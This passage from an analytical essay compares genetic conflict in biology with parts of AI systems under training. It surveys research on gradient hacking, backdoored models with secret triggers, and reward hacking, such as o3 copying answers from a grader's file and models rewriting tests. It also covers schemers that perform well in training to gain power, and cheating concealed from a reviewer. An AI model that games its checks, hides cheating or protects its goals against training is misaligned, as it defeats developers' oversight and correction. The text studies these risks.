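Another computer scientist, Eric Baum, changed the payments instead. In the late 1990s he built Hayek, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which rules bought and sold the right to act. Only one rule owned this right at a time, and only the owner collected any reward. It bought the right at auction from the previous owner, acted, and then sold the right at the next auction. Money was conserved, so a rule could receive only what another rule or the outside world paid. Rules that ran out of money disappeared,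 while rich ones financed new rules. Baum reported that Hayek learned to solve harder block-stacking puzzles than earlier learning programs had.

The left-and-right example violates both of Baum's principles. In A, two rules each receive the full reward of 1,000, so 2,000 is paid out. Splitting the reward equally would conserve money, but "always press left" would still average 250 and outbid the correct rule in B. Under single ownership, "in A, press left" can afford to bid almost 1,000 in A. "Always press left" does not distinguish between the situations, so it bids the same in both. If it bids enough to win in A, it loses nearly 1,000 each time it wins in B. If it bids less, it wins only in B, where it pays its bid and earns nothing. It therefore runs out of money unless it bids too little ever to act.

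Baum's principles also make it easier to see that in Eurisko, Tierra and the flawed classifier systems, a part could obtain credit or copies without improving the whole. In Eurisko, H59 could add its name to a discovery without penalty, and in Tierra a parasite could use its neighbour's copying routine without giving anything in return.

Conservation and ownership ensure only that the rules as a group cannot receive more reward than the outside world supplies. Rules can still gain by exploiting a loophole in the reward itself, like the crew rule in Traveller. Both principles also require separate rules with their own accounts, which an ordinary neural network does not have.

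## Parts of a neural network under gradient descent

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and large models have billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are for a batch of examples, and gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Can part of such a network last, or gain influence, while making the whole worse?

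### One step with two weights

Suppose that the correct answer to some question is 10, and that a network would give it if one small part did not interfere. This part multiplies two weights, p and q, and adds the result to the answer. With p = 2 and q = −1 it adds −2, so the network outputs 8. If the loss is the square of the error, it is

(pq)² = 4

The slope for a weight tells us how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Here the slopes are

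for p: 2pq × q = 4

for q: 2pq × p = −8

Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, p falls from 2 to 1.6 and q rises from −1 to −0.2. The part now adds −0.32, and the loss drops to about 0.1. Further steps shrink the interference until q is almost zero and p has settled near 1.6. In a real network, a procedure called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights together.

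In the network, the error itself produced a correction to both of the weights that caused it. Selection against the t haplotype is less direct. It depends on how many young a mouse leaves, and a small litter doesn't show which stretch of DNA made it small. A suppressor has to arise by mutation and then spread over many generations.

The interfering part also had no way to multiply. A distorter takes its rival's places among the offspring, but every weight in a network carries over to the next training step, so a part can't bias which weights are passed on. Gradient descent overwrites each weight with a new value and doesn't copy successful parts to other places in the network.

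There are nevertheless mathematical results that treat gradient descent and natural selection as the same process. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the Price equation as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ can be the average traits of a population or the weights of a network. The slope of performance is f, and M rescales it. In natural selection, M describes how traits vary and covary in the population. The term b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. As the population narrows towards a single point, the equation comes to describe one set of weights following the slope of performance.

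*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) proves that several forms of gradient descent faithfully simulate an evolving population when a particular kind of noise is added. But the proof is for asexual populations, which pass on each genome more or less intact. Whole sets of weights compete in such a population, and no weight can reach more offspring than the others in its set. The equivalence therefore covers selection between carriers but not the kind of selection that favours distorters.

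Natural selection may not be the best comparison, since, as Pope pointed out, it trained brains only indirectly. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) raises the same objection, and one reply suggests comparing gradient descent with the bacterium *E. coli* instead. *E. coli* spends more time swimming straight where there is more food and otherwise tumbles at random, which is enough to bring a single bacterium to food without any copying or selection.

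### Demons in imperfect search

Something like selection might still happen without copying. Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a hilly surface whose height represents the loss. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can keep it from a steep drop on the other side. When two bumps push it in different directions, it follows one push and leaves the other bump behind. If some bumps get taller further along the path, those that steer the ball towards their own taller stretches will keep steering it, and the ball may end up moving slowly along a nearly flat valley between high walls. Wentworth calls these self-reinforcing structures demons, though he is agnostic about whether they would be intelligent.

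His examples come from outside machine learning. Chemical systems tend towards lower energy, but barriers slow many reactions. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower barriers in ways that produced more of the same chemicals, and life developed from there. His other examples are genes that bias their own transmission and managers who do what makes them look good, including changing how the company evaluates managers.

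A commenter asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum, a point where every small step leads upwards. Wentworth answered that demons involve competition, because the ball systematically ends up beside the bumps that steer it best. This can happen only if a bump that steers the ball now tends to keep steering it later. He would not expect demons on a surface of unrelated random bumps, and he did not settle exactly which surfaces produce them.

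A reader responded in February 2020 with a toy model called Tessellating Hills, which has the loss

L = −x₀ + ε(x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + xₙsₙ)

Each s is a bumpy function of all the coordinates, the sum of five random waves. The first term pushes x₀ up steadily, and the small constant ε makes the bumps weak at first. But s₇, for example, is multiplied by x₇, so if its ridges deflect some of the movement along x₀ into a rise in x₇, the ridges grow and deflect more of it.

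The main run had 16 coordinates besides x₀, with ε = 0.0025. All started at zero and took 5,000 steps of constant size, with random noise added. For about 2,500 steps x₀ rose steadily while the others wandered. Then one combination of patterns grew rapidly, and by step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley.

This shows that a self-reinforcing trap can form on a fairly simple surface. It is little evidence of how often one forms in a real network, as the model's creator agreed, because the formula builds in the reinforcement by multiplying each pattern by its own coordinate. It is also unclear whether the patterns competed. Another programmer got a similar trap with only one coordinate besides x₀, and so no rival pattern, which suggests that the search may just have got stuck on the first suitable ridge.

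### Gradient hacking

Evan Hubinger introduced the term "gradient hacking" in 2019. He had in mind a model that has its own goal, knows it is in training and behaves well to keep that goal. Such a model might arrange its calculations so that training does not change the goal. For example, it could check whether its goal has changed and fail badly if it has. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would not make the change, and the model would never actually have to fail.

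Ngo (2021), in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, doubts that this works. Suppose that training favours more of some trait, and that the model fails whenever the trait passes a sharp threshold. Just below the threshold, the gradient still favours more of the trait, because it does not reflect the failure beyond the threshold. Gradient descent moves in finite steps, so one of them eventually crosses. The model then fails, and training favours weakening the check that made it fail. If the model instead fails slightly more as the trait increases, its loss is higher and training favours weakening the check from the start.

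Hubinger replied that a deceptive model would already have an almost perfect loss, so its goal would need protection only from random drift. Ngo thinks that models will rarely reach perfect scores on tasks as complex as real-world ones, and that developers can always set harder tasks. Ngo's answer seems sufficient for models that training can still improve.

Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, compared gradient hacking with meiotic drive in April 2025. She described two possibilities and presented both as speculation. In the first, which is Hubinger's, a model has a goal and protects it. She likened this to cancer, whose cells escape the body's controls. The second requires no goal. A circuit, meaning a group of weights that together do some job, might resist change because updates don't reach it or because disturbing it raises the loss. Elmore found this more like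 meiotic drive.

That second comparison is rather loose, because a distorter becomes more common while a resistant circuit only persists. If disturbing the circuit raises the loss because the circuit does something useful, it lasts for the same reason that most genes do. It would keep the network from improving only if a better arrangement existed that small steps could not reach, and then it would resemble Wentworth's valley more than the t haplotype.

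The peacock's tail may be a closer biological parallel. Once peahens prefer large tails, males with large tails have more young, and so do their sons. The tail and the preference reinforce each other until the danger from predators outweighs the gain. In *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, Kidd (2022) concludes that this isn't gradient hacking, because no agent chose large tails as a goal. He thinks something quite similar could still arise in training without an agent. However, gradient descent has no population in which such a preference could spread, and Kidd expects evolution to be much noisier and more easily trapped than gradient descent.

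### Recombination and dropout

Elmore also wrote that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, which she considers the genome's main way of aligning genes with the organism. Recombination keeps changing which other genes a gene is inherited with, so a gene cannot rely on staying with a particular few and does best by contributing to whatever organism it is in.

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so the others have to work without them. Nitish Srivastava and his colleagues, who described the method in 2014, wrote that a theory about the role of sex in evolution partly motivated it. According to *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), this theory holds that selection in sexual populations favours alleles that work adequately with many genetic partners. *Continuous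 Dropout* (2019) explains that this might help because performing a function in several ways, each using a few genes, is more robust than performing it in one way that requires a large set of genes adapted to each other.

Elmore's claim therefore needs some qualification, but it is largely right for large language models, the models that people worry about most. Dropout breaks up combinations of units that work together, much as recombination breaks up combinations of genes. But it doesn't move parts from one network to another, and the finished model uses all the units. Dropout has also fallen out of use in large language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) explains that these models are usually trained on each text only once and so have little opportunity to memorise it, which is the problem dropout was meant to reduce. The paper's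 test models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, did better on language tasks without dropout.

The lack of recombination may not matter much, though. Selection needs many generations of recombination to separate an allele's effect from those of other genes, whereas backpropagation calculates a separate slope for each weight at every step. Each slope measures the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay as they are, so it doesn't show how the weight would perform if the other weights had different values. Dropout provides some of that variety by randomly switching off units during training.

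### Why hand-built examples fall apart

Some researchers have tried to build gradient hackers. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (Gao, 2021) summarises a discussion at EleutherAI, an open research group, about choosing the weights for one by hand. In the main design, one subnetwork does the assigned task and a second has a different objective. An enforcement mechanism spoils the first subnetwork's output whenever the second does badly at its objective. Training would then lower the loss by making the second subnetwork better at that objective.

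But disabling the enforcement mechanism would also lower the loss, and so would making the objective easier. Gradient descent moves the parameters in all these directions at once, just as it changed both p and q, so the design fails unless something protects the mechanism and the objective from updates.

Gao considers several kinds of protection. Multiplying a part's output by zero shields the part completely, as p was shielded once q had almost reached zero, but the part then has no effect on anything. A function shaped like a staircase passes some information through and has a slope of zero on each step. Whether training could produce such a function or keep it stable is unclear, and it wouldn't work in the enforcement mechanism, because slopes have to pass back through the mechanism for the second subnetwork to learn. A part might also be protected by doing something that another part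 of the network needs, but that other part can change too.

A commenter suggested redundancy. If there were two copies of the mechanism and either could spoil the output alone, then weakening just one of them would make no difference, and neither would have a slope. A reply gave a short proof that this fails if a smooth function C combines the outputs of the copies, f₁ and f₂. Suppose that neither copy has a slope when the two agree:

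∂C/∂f₁ = ∂C/∂f₂ = 0 whenever f₁ = f₂

If both outputs change together, C changes at the rate 0 + 0 = 0. C therefore stays the same as long as the copies agree, whatever they output, so they can't influence the network. The commenter objected that the copies don't need a combining function, since each could spoil a different stage of the calculation. The group did not find a good example, or a proof that none exists.

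The AI researcher Beren Millidge also failed to construct toy gradient hackers by hand, and he argued in 2023 that they are probably impossible under an ideal version of gradient descent with fixed data. If a harmful part of the network corrupts another part, the same gradient step weakens the harmful part's inputs, internal workings and outputs, and makes the other part less sensitive to it. Ideal gradient descent keeps no memory of earlier losses, so good performance now doesn't protect the harmful part later. It also uses only the slope at the current point, so a higher loss further away doesn't affect the step.

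Millidge expects gradient hackers to arise more easily under cruder methods, such as genetic algorithms, that accept helpful changes without finding the most helpful ones. The known cases so far fit this expectation. Parts of Tierra, Eurisko and the early classifier systems gained in ways that benefited only themselves, and none of these systems had a procedure that traced errors back to every part that contributed to them.

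### Where a harmful part could survive

Real training departs from the ideal in ways that Millidge thinks could let a harmful part persist. Developers usually cap the size of updates, so a part with enormous weights might take a long time to remove. If the cap were 0.001 per weight per step, a weight of 100 would need 100,000 steps to reach zero. Very flat regions of the loss also slow training, and some networks contain operations that block gradients altogether. Developers can check for all three conditions.

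Developers average the slopes over a batch of examples, so a part that does harm on some examples and good on others could receive no overall correction. But the slopes cancel only if weakening the part would raise the loss on some examples as much as it lowered it on others, so such a part need not be a burden overall. Training also isn't strictly without memory, because Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, combines slopes from earlier steps, as Frank notes.

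Gao's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) makes the problem more precise. If the training data are fixed, so is the whole loss surface, and the weights only determine where on it the network is. A harmful part can then last if training settles in a minimum that includes it, or if training doesn't settle. (When a model's outputs affect its later training data, as in reinforcement learning, the surface itself can change.)

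Gao imagines one minimum where the model always performs well and another, with slightly higher loss, where it does something extremely dangerous 1% of the time. He suspects that training seldom gets stuck in very bad minima, because a loss surface with so many dimensions nearly always has some direction that leads down. A more ordinary problem is that developers often stop training large models before they settle into a minimum, to save computing power, so a part that was slowly disappearing could still be there.

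Harm that never occurs in training is harder to rule out. In another of Gao's examples, a network reads handwritten digits perfectly but does something catastrophic if an image contains the factors of a particular huge number. If no training image contains them, the loss is the same with or without the extra circuit. In an appendix to *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, Starlight (2026) explains why training may not remove such circuits. In common designs, a unit that is inactive on an example passes back a slope of zero or nearly zero, so the example hardly changes the weights leading into the unit. A dormant circuit can therefore persist, although this gives it no advantage.

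Experiments offer little evidence that gradient hacking can preserve a harmful behaviour that comes up in training. In an informal early test, a researcher trained a network to misread one digit as another while keeping the slopes on those images at zero, but further training with correct labels still fixed the error. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* draws on research into making a model's safety properties survive later training. One method optimises the weights directly for such resistance, yet several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning can undo it. A gradient hacker would have to achieve something similar using only the network's own calculations.

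That argument covers only training on examples with known answers, and better methods may appear. A commenter suggests that a behaviour with a secret trigger might be very hard to remove without knowing the trigger, as one would expect of a dormant circuit. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that pass safety tests but misbehave after a single ordinary training step.

### Experts that gain by being chosen

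Developers have thoroughly documented one feedback loop among the parts of a network. It occurs in the mixture-of-experts layers of many large language models, which contain many subnetworks called experts. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a component called the router scores all the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. This saves computing power, but the token doesn't train the experts that the router doesn't select.

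An expert that happens to be chosen more often at the start therefore gets more training, becomes more useful and is chosen still more. The router also learns mainly through the experts it selects, so its training provides little information about how useful the others could become. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that routers without a countermeasure usually end up relying on a small subset of the experts.

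The older countermeasure is an extra term in the loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form for n experts as

n(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where f is the share of selections that go to an expert and P is the average probability that the router gives it. If four experts are used equally, the sum is 4 × 4 × (1/4)² = 1. If one expert gets everything, it is 4. Developers add a small multiple of this to the loss. Too small a multiple has little effect, and too large a one makes the model worse at its main task. The extra term can also make the router less discriminating. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026), the sets of weights that the router uses to score different experts became nearly three times as similar to each other as they did under a newer method.

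The newer method adds an adjustable bias, b, to each expert's score. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) gives the rule for updating it after every step:

new b = old b + u × sign(1/E − load)

E is the number of experts. An expert's load is the share of selections it received, and its fair share is 1/E, or 12.5% with eight experts. The rule lowers an overused expert's bias by a fixed amount u and raises an underused expert's bias by the same amount. Suppose u is 0.001 and an overused expert's score is 0.1 higher than an underused one's. If the scores don't change, the bias updates offset 0.002 of that gap per step and all of it after 50 steps.

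The bias affects which experts the router selects, but not how much each selected expert contributes to the output. Gradient descent can't alter the bias, just as Eurisko's heuristics couldn't alter the code that Lenat had set aside. Even so, the method doesn't always keep the load stable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines the method with a small balancing term in the loss. Its routing could still become unstable late in training, until the developers made u shrink gradually.

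This feedback looks more like waste than conflict. An uneven load isn't necessarily bad for the model. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that computer hardware works best with an even load, while the model may need its experts to specialise unevenly. An uneven load does harm when it leaves experts undertrained and their capacity unused. A favoured expert gets some of its influence from a head start, but gradient descent doesn't reward it for being chosen. It changes all the experts to lower the same loss, so if one attracted more tokens while making the answers worse, training would tend to correct both that expert and the router. Gardner and Úbeda's definition of conflict requires a change that benefits one part and harms another, and these parts have no separate interests.

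A part of a network learns only from the updates it receives, and developers can also make use of this. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that directs updates during reinforcement learning so that unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a task, collects in a part that developers can later remove. The method compared well with alternatives in tests on models of up to 8 billion weights, but the cheating sometimes remained after removal.

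## Behaviours that gain influence under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training material, whereas a network that learns from fixed examples can't affect which examples come next. The model attempts a task, a program or another model gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A behaviour that scores well will appear in more of the model's later attempts, so a behaviour can affect whether training strengthens it.

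Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for coding, where they can run tests on a model's program and reward the model when the program passes. If the model passes without solving the problem, for instance by rewriting the tests, training strengthens that behaviour just as it would strengthen a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### The replicator equation

Suppose that a model has several ways of doing one kind of task. Option i makes up a share wᵢ of its attempts and earns an average reward rᵢ, while r̄ is the average over all attempts. Under a standard method called the natural policy gradient, the share changes at the rate

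dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator equation, and for them w is a type's share of a population and r is its fitness. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives it for a learner that chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options. Applying it to a language model assumes that training changes how often the model uses each option but not the options themselves.

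Suppose that an honest solution to a coding task earns 0.8 on average, because it sometimes fails, and that exploiting a faulty test always earns 1.0. The exploit starts at 1% of attempts, so its odds are 1 to 99. The average reward affects both options equally, so the odds grow at a rate of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2:

odds at time t = (1/99) × e^(0.2t)

The exploit makes up half of all attempts when the odds equal 1, which happens at t = ln 99 / 0.2, or about 23 time units. After another 23 time units, it makes up 99%. A rarer exploit can take over sooner if its advantage is larger. One that started at 0.1% of attempts with an advantage of 0.4 would reach half after about 17 time units.

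The ordinary policy gradient slows the growth of rare behaviours because it multiplies each option's advantage by the option's own share, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out. In the example, the exploit's odds at first grow about fifty times more slowly than under the replicator equation, and the exploit needs about 270 time units to reach a share of one half. Common behaviours also gain a lasting benefit. When two options tie for the highest reward, their ratio stays the same under the replicator equation, but *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the more common one pulls ahead under the ordinary gradient.

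Many developers use a method called GRPO, which makes several attempts at the same task and judges each against the others. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what it does when the test makes mistakes. The outcome depends on

J = share of correct solutions that pass − share of wrong solutions that pass

Wrong solutions die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. When J is positive, a less reliable test only slows their decline. A test that fails 20% of correct solutions and passes every exploit has a J of −0.2. Rad and colleagues varied J while training a model with 3 billion weights on Python tasks, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

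These equations can't create a behaviour, because a share of zero stays at zero. The model must first produce an exploit by chance. If each attempt has a 1% chance of containing it, 16 attempts at a task will include it 15% of the time and 64 attempts 47% of the time. The full equation in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* also has terms for the randomness of sampled rewards, so a rare behaviour can disappear by chance even if it earns high rewards, as a new P element can in a small cage.

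*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded reward hacks taking over in 325 training runs with small models on programming problems. In one setup, the model could hack by writing the function that tested its own solution. In another, it could see some of the tests and write code that returned only their answers. The paper measured when half of the attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach that point sooner. More attempts per problem could speed up the takeover, and putting easy problems first tended to do so.

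The simple equation leaves out the possibility that rewarding a hack on one problem could make hacks on other problems more likely. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that included this effect and used it to choose the order of the problems. In real training, these orders delayed the takeover by 97% on average.

### The behavioral selection model

The same behaviour can have different causes inside a model, and the difference may not show until after training. Barzdukas and colleagues built a simple case by training a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical.

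They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A but fell from 40% to zero on B. Training had never rewarded refusing B questions. The refusals spread because they were part of a policy that did well on A, much as harmful mutations spread with the t haplotype because they sit beside the genes that cause drive.

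Barzdukas and colleagues describe this as a special case of the behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in December 2025. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that affects the AI's actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is how much it changes those actions. One could estimate it by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change.

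Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal graph to predict which patterns will gain influence. In their example, a coding model's actions affect how many tests it passes and the score a second model gives its work. These two results determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns have influence once the model is deployed. That influence then affects longer-term outcomes, such as who has power. To predict a pattern's success, one identifies the actions it would lead to and follows the arrows from them to the pattern's influence.

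A pattern directed at raising the reward figure in the log files gains influence if the best available way to raise it is to pass more tests, because that also raises the reward used in training. The pattern gains no influence from editing the logs if the edits leave the reward used in training unchanged.

On this graph, three kinds of motive fit training best:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
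- Schemers aim at something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power, and do well in training as a means to it.
- Kludges are mixtures of local motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversation, which together earn a high reward.

"Motive" here is a way of predicting behaviour and implies nothing about how the network works inside. Human motives, such as the desires for food, sex and status, are most like kludges. If the reward is flawed, the motives developers intend fit it less well than any of these three, because an honest model gives up reward that a faulty test would have given it.

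A model may not end up with the best-fitting motive. Reinforcement learning usually starts with a model that has learned to imitate human text, and many models probably finish training without ever having tried some of the hacks that would have been rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore combine fit with a prior, meaning how likely each motive was for other reasons. A single motive that works everywhere may be simpler for a network to represent than many local ones. They also suggest that schemers may be more likely because many long-term goals would lead to scheming. A reader objected that counting these goals is of little use unless we know which goals networks tend to learn. This objection seems right, since a goal that networks rarely learn adds little to the probability of scheming, however many variants of it one can list.

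Developers also test their models and retrain those that behave badly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a test in which developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward should accept, while one that seeks influence in deployment should refuse, because accepting would lead developers to retrain it. If developers repeatedly remove the motives that such tests reveal, they could therefore be left with the ones that are hardest to detect.

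Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers are generally less dangerous than schemers. Each copy of a reward-seeking model would care only about its own reward, so one copy would readily report another. The main near-term danger it identifies is that models will do work that looks good wherever people can check it and is poor elsewhere. This is a particular risk in safety research because its quality is hard to check.

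Mallen has since said that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, meaning an AI system's own reasoning about what to pursue, and that this might turn out to be the main source of the system's motives. He also notes that culture explains much of what people want, and expects something similar in AI systems once they can remember and communicate over long periods. The order of events in training could also matter, because if training penalises a clumsy hack early on, the system may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. The behavioral selection model is therefore a better guide to what a reward favours than to what an advanced system will want.

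### Reward hacking in recent models

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It came across a file intended for the grading program and copied the answers from it. The share of attempts in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from zero to 13.9% across models.

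Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had the same design and initial training. V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of attempts, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning encourages models to exploit shortcuts, although their later training also differed in other ways. Closing the shortcuts reduced exploitation by 88% without making the models less successful at the tasks.

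The problem has persisted in newer models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every frontier coding model tested searched for an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on hard tasks. Gui attributes this to earlier training on tasks where the answer was available in the files. That explanation is plausible, but Gui observed only finished models and did not follow their training.

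Models sometimes hack rewards on tasks they were not trained on. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models pursued a visible score to the detriment of a hidden safety goal on such tasks, and that reinforcement learning did not correct this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in 21 games and found that hacking in one setting did not predict hacking in another. The second result fits a mixture of motives specific to particular settings better than a single drive for reward, though a reward-seeking model could also hack inconsistently if it missed some loopholes.

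Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They described the hacks in some models' instructions and asked those models not to use them, but most of them learned to hack anyway.

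Other models learned about the hacks from made-up documents. Of these, the two Olmo models later hacked during reinforcement learning, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo models then misbehaved about 6 to 13% of the time, averaged over several tests. Much of this came from one test about framing a colleague, where the rate was 15 to 65%. However, two of the four models already misbehaved more after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Hacking can therefore spread reliably in training without reliably causing wider misbehaviour.

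### A bad criterion or a conflict

In the worked example, the exploit displaces the honest solution much as a distorter displaces its rival allele. But the model's average reward also rises, from 0.802 to nearly 1.0. Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, the average can never fall. It changes at the rate

dr̄/dt = w₁(r₁ − r̄)² + w₂(r₂ − r̄)² + …

and every term on the right is zero or positive. The t haplotype, by contrast, spreads while reducing the number of young that its carriers raise, which is the very thing that selection among mice depends on.

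The exploit harms the developers' purpose, which doesn't appear in the equation. A fruit grower who wants sweet apples but selects trees by the size of their fruit may get large, bland apples, although no gene has gained at the expense of the tree. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports an extreme case in models trained on mathematics with another model as judge. The models ended their answers with unrelated problems that they had already solved. The judge marked those instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

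Selection favours genes that suppress a distorter, but nothing comparable happens in the network, because the exploit earns reward and training strengthens every part that helps with it. Developers therefore have to correct the reward or prevent the behaviour in some other way.

For a conflict in the biological sense, a pattern would need a way to gain influence without helping the system that carries it. Eurisko's H59 did this by adding its name to discoveries that other heuristics had made. A similar habit in a language model, such as writing a particular phrase whenever it has already solved the task, would gain nothing on average. The phrase would appear only in successful attempts and share the credit for them, but so would anything else the model wrote at that point. The policy gradient favours an action only if it does better than the alternatives in the same situation, so the phrase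 could spread only by chance.

A behaviour could more plausibly gain influence through sabotage. Redwood Research notes that GRPO could reward an attempt for spoiling other attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts would each earn 0.8, but one damages shared files and the other three earn only 0.2. The average falls to 0.35. The attempt that caused the damage still earns 0.8, well above average, so training strengthens the sabotage. This closely resembles the t haplotype's effect on rival sperm. The average reward can fall here because each attempt's reward depends on what the others do. Redwood Research gives no example of this happening, and developers can prevent it by running the attempts separately.

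Some training methods can also weaken the link between reward and influence, because they limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, often to about 20%. Beyond that limit, extra reward has no effect. A pattern that earns modest rewards for many actions could therefore gain more influence than one that earns a larger total from a few.

Separate rewards can create conflict within one model's work. Suppose developers train a model to review the work it has just done, and reward the review separately for reporting any cheating. Concealing the cheating would benefit the actions that produced the work but lose the review its reward, which fits Gardner and Úbeda's definition of conflict. Because training credits the review only with its own reward, it favours protecting the earlier work no more than natural selection favours an animal helping a stranger, even though the same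 weights produce both the work and the review. This conflict is useful to developers because the review acts as a suppressor. The review could fail once the cheating is too subtle for developers to recognise, since they would then not reward it for reporting the cheating.

A pattern might also gain influence without any reward, by leading the model to write something that makes other copies behave the same way. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that an ambitious goal that arose in a single copy could spread this way through shared memory. In experiments, cheating has already spread between AI agents.

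## Text and personas that spread through chatbots and their users

Behaviour can spread among AI systems through text as well as through reward. A model can read what a person or another model has written and write something similar, which a third then reads. The text multiplies, and the models and people are its carriers. People copied texts this way long before chatbots existed, and scholars have argued for half a century about whether natural selection explains which texts and ideas become common.

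### Memes and chain letters

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins introduced memes, units of copied culture such as tunes, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots. He argued that a meme can become common because it spreads well from mind to mind, even if it doesn't benefit the people who hold it.

Attempts to build a science of memes had little success, and a journal on the subject stopped publishing in 2005. Critics pointed out that nobody could say where one meme ends and the next begins, and that people often change ideas on purpose. The theory can also become circular, because calling an idea a successful meme explains nothing if the only evidence that it is good at spreading is that it has spread.

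The anthropologist Dan Sperber made a more precise objection in 2000, arguing that something is a copy only if the features that make it similar to the original came from the original. A recording of laughter can make people laugh, but it triggers something they could already do rather than teaching them how. Sperber thought that much of culture spreads this way, as people rebuild ideas from hints and from what is already in their minds. This distinction matters for chatbots because millions of people talk to the same model, and it may produce similar text for many of them with very little prompting.

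Chain letters avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare them word by word. A typical one promises luck to anyone who sends out copies and threatens disaster to anyone who doesn't. Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma collected 33 versions of one letter that had circulated between 1980 and 1995. In 2003 they published a family tree, built with a method that also works on genomes. They could work out how the versions were related because people who copied the letter also copied its spelling mistakes and altered names.

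A family tree shows copying and inherited variation, but some versions could have become common by luck. Lada Adamic and her colleagues reported better evidence of selection in 2014, from thousands of texts that Facebook users had copied into their status updates. One text about health care existed in more than 100,000 variants, and roughly one copy in ten introduced a new change. Certain phrases, such as requests to repost, made people more likely to copy a text, and these phrases also appeared in texts on unrelated subjects. The texts therefore underwent selection, because differences in wording affected how often people copied them and later copies inherited those differences.

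### Spiral personas

A chatbot's persona is the character it speaks as. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "spiral personas", which appeared in many people's long conversations with ChatGPT. These personas claimed to be conscious and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and awakening, and many of their users began to spread such personas to others.

Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. By the time readers asked about the scale, Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

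Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released it in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. An update on 27 March is the most likely trigger. ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, which users credited, arrived on 10 April, slightly too late to explain the start of the rise.

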